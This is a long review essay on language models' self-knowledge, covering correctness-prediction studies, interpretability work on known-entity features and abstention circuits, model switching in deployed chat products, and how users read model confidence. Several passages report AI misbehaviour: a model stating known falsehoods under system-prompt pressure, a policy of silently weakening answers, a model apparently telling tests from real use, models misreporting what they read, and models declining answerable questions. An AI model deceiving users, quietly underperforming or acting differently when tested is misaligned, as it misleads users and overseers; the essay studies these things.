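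Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer each MMLU question correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same. These two figures can't show whether either model had learned anything useful, but Xiao and colleagues' other tests also found no advantage for a model predicting its own correctness.

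Their more practical result is that a record of models' past answers helps predict whether an answer is correct. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the right and wrong answers of eight models. On MMLU, its predictions of correctness had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama 3 70B's own confidence. It worked less well on new kinds of questions, so its advantage may be smaller on a niche subject with no record of past answers.

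### Where models know different things

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like these can hide privileged access because models often get the same questions right and wrong. The three models it tested, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On those questions, anything that predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

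Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well in most cases. They then looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, classifiers that used the model's own activity did about 5% better, and this held for every combination of model and dataset. They had no advantage on mathematics questions.

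Choosing questions on which the two models' results differ puts the other model's classifier at a disadvantage, because activity showing that the other model knows an answer is misleading on those questions. But the same disadvantage applied to mathematics, where no gap appeared, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The result also fits an early finding by Kadavath and colleagues that each model was slightly more confident on questions that only it got right.

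This is the best evidence here that a model contains private information about which facts it knows. But the evidence comes from classifiers, and a model may not use that information when it describes itself. The effect is also small and appears on the questions whose outcome is hardest to predict. For a niche subject that one model knows and another doesn't, the model's internal activity might be slightly more informative than the subject's fame. These results don't establish whether the model's "yes" when asked if it knows the subject would also be more informative.

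Singh and colleagues are sceptical of stronger claims. One experiment they examined asked models to predict how strongly they would favour a fact from their weights over a contradictory statement in the context, such as "The capital of France is Rome". The models did better than chance, but a simple classifier that saw only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well. With Llama 3 70B, the classifier sorted the cases into three groups with 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for the model. The task can therefore be done without access to any belief, so the models' success doesn't show that they could sense the strength of their own beliefs. The classifier may have had many more examples to learn from, so its result doesn't prove that the model used the names in the same way.

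Singh and colleagues also argue that private information alone isn't enough for introspection. A program could accurately warn whenever one of its internal values was too high without representing that state as its own. This distinction matters more for theories of self-awareness than for most users, who would be happy with a reliable warning that the model didn't know something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

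### What a numeric self-report measures

Asking a model to rate its state may also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with four emotional states in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used classifiers to track each state in the model's internal activity during conversations, and asked the model to rate it from 0 to 9. Where a rating was clearly related to the state before the question, that state explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, while the state after the question explained 13.6%. A neutral question about the length of the model's last response shifted the measured states as much as an emotional question did.

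The ratings weren't specific either. A rating was more closely related to the state it was about than to the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and emotion, and larger models did no better.

These results don't carry over directly to knowledge, and Martorell and Bianchi did not test ratings of it. Asking a model "do you know this notation?" can change its temporary activity but not its weights, so the question can't erase what the model has stored about the notation. The lack of specificity could be a greater problem. A model's 80% confidence that it knows a notation might partly reflect how familiar the name looks or how well the conversation has gone, and we couldn't tell which from the number alone.

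## Studies of the internal signals behind answering and declining

A language model that reports knowing an obscure notation may have many facts about it stored in its weights, or may only have been trained on text that mentions the name. The reply can be the same in both cases, but researchers with access to the weights can look for the difference in the model's internal activity as it processes the question.

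### Features, probes, steering and circuits

For each token it reads, a language model computes a list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the list has 2,560 numbers, and each of the model's 36 layers in turn adds its output to them. Within the layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information already in the list. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to score the possible next tokens.

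A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear when the text involves a certain thing, such as a city or an apology. The pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions between the numbers, and it can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates any list *x* as a sum of a few of them:

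$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each *d<sub>j</sub>* is one of the autoencoder's directions, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Researchers label each direction after reading the texts that activate it, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the list and predicts something from it, such as whether the model will answer correctly. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may make no use of it. To find out what a direction does, researchers can steer the model by adding some multiple α of the direction to the list and watching how the output changes:

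$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

A circuit is a group of features or components, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour.

### A default of declining and a familiar name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, answers some questions and declines others. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, traced which features influenced which on a single prompt, and checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

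Outside a chat format, the model continued the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about such a person, and a sport is the most likely kind of word to come next. When a user asked in a chat what sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

Features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer" promoted the apology. Other features that are active in almost any chat prompt activated these, so the model seems to lean towards declining whatever the user asks. The unfamiliar name activated "unknown name" features, which also promoted declining. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

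Changing the features had roughly the expected effects. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can produce a false answer without researchers intervening. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. It said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressed the model's tendency to decline. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these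 features strongly enough, the model declined.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a misfire, in which the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is milder, since the model associated him with the right field and picked a plausible paper from it. Li's comparison of names and founding years suggests that such partial knowledge may be the more common danger.

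This account would explain the invented summary in the opening example. After seeing a few dozen papers in training, the model might recognize the notation's name without having learned its founder or central theorem. Recognizing the name would then suppress the model's tendency to decline, and it would fill in the missing details with plausible ones. This explanation is an extrapolation, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model processes requests for single facts, not the question "do you know X?"

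The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. They had to change the features by much more than the features normally vary, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

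### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in open models, using many more names. They had Gemma 2 models complete facts, such as who directed a film, about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

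They then searched dictionaries of features for those that were active much more often on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked each feature by its worst result across the four kinds of name, to avoid picking one that worked only for films, for example. The best features came from the middle layers. The top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the top feature for known names responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

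When Ferrando and colleagues strongly steered Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, the model declined far fewer of the questions than normal. Steering with the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

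The dictionaries came from the pretrained version of Gemma, but the features changed how the chat version behaved. Chat training may therefore have connected an existing signal to declining. The unknown-entity feature also seemed to interfere with recall. Certain attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and steering with this feature made them attend less to the name, even a known one. If this also happens without steering, the model could have more trouble recalling facts it has stored about a notation when the notation's name looks unfamiliar.

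Ferrando and colleagues also came close to testing a knowledge claim when they asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, and told it to answer yes or no. The model favoured "yes" even for names it didn't know. Steering with the unknown-entity feature weakened its preference for "yes" over "no" for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature slightly strengthened that preference for unknown ones. The features therefore somewhat influenced the model's claims, but not enough to overcome its general tendency to say yes.

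### Why steering doesn't show normal use

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether these features have the same effect without steering. They first repeated the original experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with 400 questions about unknown names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316. The original study's method of matching stock phrases would have counted 369 abstentions with steering, but another language model, which agreed well with human raters, classified some of those replies as containing an answer.

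The steering added a vector with about twice the magnitude of the activation vector it changed. On unedited questions, the feature's value had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7, but steering raised it to about 118. Che and Li therefore set the feature to chosen values on 400 new questions. At 15.5, near the top of its normal range, the model abstained on 154 questions, compared with 148 when they left the feature unchanged. At 117.8, it abstained on 196.

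In the second experiment, which changed only the last token of the name, even the extreme value raised abstention by just 12 percentage points. The first experiment changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt and raised abstention by 46 points. Much of the published effect therefore seems to depend on also changing the tokens after the name.

A large enough change to a feature's value can alter behaviour through parts of the model that the feature never affects in ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that the feature normally causes that behaviour. To find out what a feature normally does, Che and Li ran three tests using only values that it takes on ordinary questions.

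For installation, they paired a question about a known name with one about an unknown name, and copied the feature's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one. If the feature is sufficient to cause abstention, the model should now abstain as often as it does for unknown names. Gemma normally abstained on 45 of 148 questions about known names and 86 of 148 about unknown ones. After installation of the unknown-entity feature, it abstained on 50 of the questions about known names, so the feature carried over

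$$\frac{50-45}{86-45} \approx 0.12$$

of the difference. Removal is the reverse test, in which the value from the known name goes into the question about the unknown one. If the model relies on the feature, abstention should fall. It fell from 86 to 83, or 7% of the difference.

A rescue test checks whether an effect passes through a feature. The researchers first changed an earlier layer so that unknown names looked more like known ones, which reduced abstention. They then restored the normal value at a later layer and measured how much of the lost abstention returned. They ran this test on broader directions, calculated from the average difference in activity between known and unknown names, but not on the two published features. For comparison, they also tested a set of 147 features that a very small model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

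| Share of the normal difference | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% | not run |
| Broad known–unknown direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% | 9% |
| Broad known–unknown direction, Llama | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| Singular–plural features, Pythia | 95% | 95% | 88% |

(The rescue figures are shares of the effect of the earlier change.)

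These tests can give high figures, as they did for the grammar features, although the rescue figure fell to 56% when Che and Li wrote the values into the model another way. The figures for the published features are low but imprecise. With only 148 pairs, the true installation figure for the unknown-entity feature could be anywhere from zero to about a third, so the feature could still play a modest role in normal abstention.

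The broad directions gave opposite results in the two models. In Llama, installing the value from an unknown name was nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other components carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value eliminated most of the difference in abstention, but installing it produced only about a quarter of that difference. A signal can therefore play a role even when one of these tests shows little effect.

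In another test, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher over 500 pairs when a question used an entity's common name instead of a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying the full activation vector at the last token of the common name into the rare-name question recovered nearly all of that gain (10.6 points), while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. Familiarity therefore seems to affect what Gemma recalls through activity at the name that the published feature mostly doesn't capture.

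Che and Li didn't test the features in Claude. But Lindsey and colleagues also had to use unusually strong interventions, so their circuit is open to the same doubt. Both studies support the idea that a familiar name makes a model more willing to answer, but there is much less support for the claim that one identifiable feature works as the switch.

The unedited results also help in judging self-reports. Gemma and Llama both abstained on about 30% of the questions about names they were counted as knowing. Gemma answered 42% of the questions about unknown names, and Llama answered 25%. Some of the abstentions on known names were probably sensible, since a model could know two facts about a film without knowing the one in the question.

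*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found an even wider gap between detecting an unfamiliar name and acting on it. In four models with 1 to 9 billion weights, a direction in the internal activity separated fabricated names from real ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1), yet steering along it barely changed the models' behavior. Closer examination showed that steering made fabrication worse, apparently because a mechanism that copies the name into the reply outweighed the signal's effect. Rotating the direction by 15 degrees towards one that controls refusal raised the refusal rate on a separate test from 13% to 60%. Fabricated names are probably easier to detect than real names that a model does not know. Che and Li separated known from unknown real names with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, each using a single published feature.

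### The margin between answering and declining

Even if a model detects that it can't answer, it still has to produce one reply or the other. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this choice in the scores for the first token of the reply. They compiled a set *A* of 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and put all other tokens in a set *C*. If *z<sub>t</sub>* is the score of token *t*, the margin for a question is

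$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

A margin of zero or more favors answering, and a negative margin favors abstaining. The sign matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as an answer and then switched to abstaining.

The study tested ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no known answer, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the model has to answer from a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and one of those documents is missing when the question is unanswerable.

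The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 and did better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. But on average it was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

| | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions still answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.82 | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 32% | 39% |
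| Ministral 3 14B | 0.88 | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 41% | 25% |
| Average of all ten models | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The last column shows that the models also declined answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B answered the fewest unanswerable questions but declined nearly half of the ones it had enough information to answer. Much of the difference between models comes from where each one sets its threshold for answering, as Pan and colleagues found when they separated caution from self-knowledge.

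To find out how the margin arises, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that each component adds its output to the same running list. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions, one from each attention head and MLP:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Here *v<sub>k</sub>* is the contribution of component *k*, and κ collects the small terms that belong to no component. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one abstaining. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising components and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated this while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them shut. The components whose gates resisted this pushing, 2 to 12% of each model's components, make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

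The contributions built up in favour of answering through about the first 80% of the layers, and looked much the same whether the model went on to answer wrongly or abstain rightly. After that, they turned sharply towards abstention on the questions the model declined, but kept favouring an answer for longer on those it wrongly answered. Qwen 3.5 4B answered one unanswerable KUQ question because late contributions towards abstention still left a margin of 3.25 in favour of answering.

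Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain arrives late and is often too weak to overturn the earlier commitment. Multiplying the outputs of the "abstention-promoting" components by up to three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. Even a factor of 1,000 didn't eliminate unwarranted answers, while applying the same factor to the "commitment-promoting" components nearly eliminated unwarranted abstentions. Che and Li's objection applies here too, because factors that large push the components' outputs far outside their normal range.

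The names of the two groups are also misleading, because the procedure sorts components by whether they raise the margin more on answerable or unanswerable questions, not by which reply they favour. A component that pushed towards abstention only on unanswerable questions would count as commitment-promoting. This may be why removing the commitment-promoting group switched 32% of all test questions from abstention to an answer and only 3% the other way. The late turn towards abstention is better evidence than the contest between the two groups, because it doesn't depend on these names.

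The separate contributions held information that the model's own choice didn't reflect. Xia and colleagues found a similar gap between models' ratings and their probabilities. A small classifier trained on these contributions was 12 percentage points more accurate than the sign of the margin at deciding whether to answer, and it cut unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. It also outperformed the margin on two datasets it hadn't been trained on.

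None of this measures knowledge of niche subjects, because the unanswerable questions, like many in AbstentionBench, don't test the limits of a model's memory. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. Their margin wouldn't work for the question "do you know this notation?", because the set *A* includes the token "I", which can begin both "I know it well" and "I don't know it".

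The margin resembles the lead that determines how often retries disagree, but the link to retries is an inference because the models always took the highest-scoring token, so the study contains no retries. In one check, Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict each model's choice from the circuit alone. The average size of the margin was 6.1 on the questions where the prediction was correct and 1.3 on the other 12%. If only two openings were possible and the temperature were 1, five retries would conflict about 1% of the time with a lead of 6.1 and 70% of the time with a lead of 1.3. On that assumption, most questions would get stable replies and a minority would get very unstable ones. This would fit the low average rate of contradiction that Graham and colleagues measured, but confirming it would require sampling the replies.

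### Whether ignorance, ambiguity and danger share a mechanism

A model may decline to answer because it lacks a fact, the question is unclear, or an answer could cause harm. If the same internal mechanism handles all three cases, training a model to be more careful about dangerous requests could also make it deny knowing about harmless subjects.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in the model's internal activity for each reason for declining, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of requests that differed only in the part relevant to that reason. For ignorance, they changed a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* to ask about an invented novel. For ambiguity, they removed the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, which shares its title with other films. For safety, they replaced a harmful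 task with a harmless one in the same sentence. They calculated each direction as the average difference in activity across 64 such pairs.

Adding or subtracting a direction in the middle layers generally raised or lowered abstention of the matching kind, while random directions of the same length had no clear effect. The ignorance and safety directions each affected all three kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected abstention due to ignorance but not safety. For example, when Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, Qwen3-4B stopped expressing doubt about a character it didn't recognise and said she was played by "Emily Lacey", an actress it had invented.

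The overlap between two directions can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 for ignorance and safety, 0.16 for ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. Pairs of random directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. But even the largest cosine, 0.19, corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so most of each direction is separate from the others.

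Other researchers have found more overlap between kinds of refusal. Itai and colleagues describe a study by Son and colleagues in which refusals based on ignorance and on safety shared a dominant component in three models and diverged mainly in the late layers. In another study, by Joad and colleagues, many kinds of refusal had distinct directions, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. Comparing directions alone may therefore understate how much the kinds of refusal have in common, because later layers can turn different signals into the same reply.

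The evidence suggests that partly separate signals feed into a shared tendency to decline. However, it comes from steering experiments, which show which signals can control abstention, not which ones normally do. Itai and colleagues tested only two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, and derived their ignorance direction entirely from invented names. That direction may represent how unfamiliar a name looks, in which case it wouldn't help a model recognise that it knows a real notation's name but little else about it.

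## Observations of deployed chat products and their users

Researchers who trace signals inside a model can hold the weights, the prompt and the settings fixed. Users of a commercial chat product control few of these and can't see some of them. If a user asks about an obscure notation on Monday and again on Tuesday, any of the three may have changed between the sessions, even though the product's name is the same.

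### What can change under one product name

A model's context often differs between sessions. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated safety checks examine everything the model reads, including saved memories, search results, files and material from connected services. Any of these can be present in one session and absent from the next.

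The hidden instructions differ between products too. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the claude.ai website's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, with no change to the weights. A programmer who sends a question straight to the model is therefore testing a slightly different system from the one a website visitor uses.

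Many products also let users or operators choose how long the model reasons. According to guidance quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much. Jung and Gonen's results for GPT-OSS 20B suggest that effort may also affect claims about unfamiliar subjects.

Published scores often come from settings that few people use. For *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at the highest, to find an upper limit. Product names can also mislead, because two names may refer to the same model. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computation in parallel on each answer.

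Developers also replace the model itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the version that followed on 9 November. The September update changed how readily the model answers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. A user who asked about a notation in August and again in September could have been told the first time that the model didn't know it and been given an answer the second time, even if the newer model knew no more about it.

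### When a different model answers

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos is for vetted organisations, while Fable is for everyone. Fable has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model may answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, Fable 5 at launch passed requests on any topic related to biology or cybersecurity to an existing model, Claude Opus 4.8.

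Anthropic has since changed some of the destinations, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching for two other Anthropic models.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with possible misuse | Development of frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
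| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No switch | No switch |

Suppose a user asks Fable about an obscure method of molecular design, a classifier flags the question, and Opus 5 replies that it isn't familiar with the method. That reply is poor evidence about what Fable knows. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged requests go to Opus 5 because it is less capable in biology than Fable.

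The Claude apps show a notice when this happens and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The app then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A user who missed the notice and asked five more times would get an answer from Opus each time, and might get a different answer from Fable in a new conversation the next day. The classifier might also let through a short question such as "do you know this method?" but flag detailed follow-up questions, in which case Opus would answer the questions meant to test a claim that Fable made.

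The classifiers read search results, files and memories, so a document about toxins could cause a switch even when the user's question is innocent. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Programmers who use the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

These switches confused professional testers in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Artificial Analysis found switches on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

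The share was far higher on some subjects. Vals AI, another testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Unless chance differences between runs were large, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions under Fable's name. Anthropic has since made the classifiers more precise, so the current share is probably lower. A toxicologist might trigger them every day, but a question about a notation for concurrent processes would be unlikely to.

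Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes an outcry over a short-lived policy under which Fable would detect requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and had these requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8. While the policy lasted, an expert could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the limit of Fable's knowledge.

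### Replies that sound like ignorance

A reply that a user takes to mean "I don't know" may result from a safety refusal or an instruction not to discuss the subject, so it does not always show that the model lacks the information.

Safety refusals can hide a great deal of knowledge. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, yet Anthropic judges that the weights behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also blocks requests for a model's word-for-word reasoning, whatever the subject, so users can't check a model's claim to know something against its full reasoning, though they can still ask it to explain itself.

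Instructions from the company that runs a service are harder to detect because users can't see them. The best evidence that such instructions can lead a model to contradict its beliefs comes from MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line. When the system prompt steered it toward such claims, it wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognised these claims as false but considered them "low-harm".

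MASK doesn't test denials of knowledge, but a model that will deny the moon landing on instruction might also say it has no information about a rival company's software, which could seem even less harmful. An honest reply would be that it can't discuss the software. Asking the same model through another service may show whether it lacks the information or was told to withhold it, since a gap in the model's knowledge would appear in both services and the instruction applies only to one.

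### Search as a remedy and a complication

When a product can search the web, a model that says "I know this notation" may have read about it only a few seconds earlier. The claim can be true and useful, but in that case it doesn't describe parametric knowledge. Asked whether it knows the notation, the same product can accurately answer "yes" in a session where it searched and "no" in one where it didn't.

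Search reduces errors on average. According to OpenAI figures reported in *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), up to 5.8% of responses from the company's recent models contained incorrect information with browsing enabled and 10.9% with it disabled. Browsing therefore cut the share of faulty responses by a little under half.

How much search helps seems to depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models from 2024 and 2025, all able to browse, on the kind of requests ChatGPT users send.

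| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The o3 and gpt-5-thinking models had the same access to the web, but o3 made a major false claim in more than one response in five, compared with about one in twenty for gpt-5-thinking. The chart doesn't show how often each model searched, so o3 may have searched less or made worse use of what it found. Accuracy may also depend heavily on which GPT-5 model answers. The first and third rows show that gpt-5-thinking made more correct claims per response than gpt-5-main and roughly half as many incorrect ones.

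None of these figures covers niche subjects separately. For these, a search may return only a few pages with little content, or a page about something else with a similar name. The closest evidence comes from Pagadala and colleagues, who gave four models passages that didn't contain the answer and found that one of the models hardly ever abstained. Poor search results may therefore leave a model as likely to make up an answer as it was without them, and the made-up answer would come with a list of links.

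A model can also misreport what it has read, or claim to have read something it hasn't, which developers call input hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8% on two tests of this, failing about one time in ten. In about 4,100 automated audits of each model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. The audits used scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often users will encounter the problem.

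### Developers' aims and the tests behind them

Anthropic asks its models to admit uncertainty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, honesty includes asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This doesn't specify how low confidence must be before a model should not guess. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be, and a chat product seldom has that information.

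In testing, Opus 4.7 pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time. At that rate, a user who asks when a nonexistent theorem was proved would get no pushback nearly a quarter of the time. The rate could differ for questions about a niche subject, which may be easier or harder than those in the test.

System cards contain less about calibration than about errors. AA-Omniscience, the main factual test in the September card, doesn't collect confidence figures, so it can't measure calibration. All the honesty tests in that card ran on Mythos 5.1, which, unlike Fable, doesn't pass questions to an Opus model, so their results are a better guide to the weights than to a session with Fable.

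Models may also behave differently outside tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but also that the newer model appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, based on its internal activity. The company saw only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's chart of production traffic is valuable because it covers real use, although it measures false claims about the world rather than claims to know a subject.

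### What forum reports can establish

Most accounts of a chat product claiming and then denying niche knowledge come from users' posts. One forum commenter suggested asking Claude whether it knows a particular research paper by its catalogue number, then asking for the title and contents. The commenter expected Claude to claim to remember the paper and to describe its contents plausibly but wrongly. The same person had seen the model claim to have gone away and read a paper when it had not.

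Like case reports in medicine, such posts can show that a behavior occurs and suggest what to test. They can't show how often it occurs, because people post about a striking contradiction and not about the many consistent answers before it. This commenter also thought that Claude did it more than its rivals, but withheld the original examples as too personal and gave no model version, settings or number of attempts.

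Those omissions matter more than they once did. A contradiction between two sessions might come from chance, a model update, a search that ran in only one of them, or a switch to Opus. A useful report would record the date, the model named on each reply, whether search and memory were on, the exact wording, and every retry, including those with unremarkable results.

### How people read confidence and abstention

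Users also have to understand a model's self-report correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost between the model and the user. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and participants did not see the models' internal probabilities.

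The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 people who read ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. According to UC Irvine (2025), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the lead researcher calls these two shortfalls the discrimination gap and the calibration gap.

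The other 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Reading "I am not sure" appropriately lowered their confidence. Longer explanations raised it without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence). Most participants, like someone asking about an unfamiliar notation, were not experts on the subject. Such a reader may find an invented summary of several paragraphs more persuasive than a correct one of two lines.

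Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. However, no participant used a system that did this; Steyvers and colleagues simulated one by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. The matching also did not make participants' own answers more accurate. They went along with the model in 82% of their multiple-choice responses. They could sense that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

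People also dislike being told that a model can't answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each rated 18 replies to general questions. Some replies were true and some false, and for most participants two or four were abstentions, which the study calls refusals. The replies seemed to be generated live, but the researchers had prepared them in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

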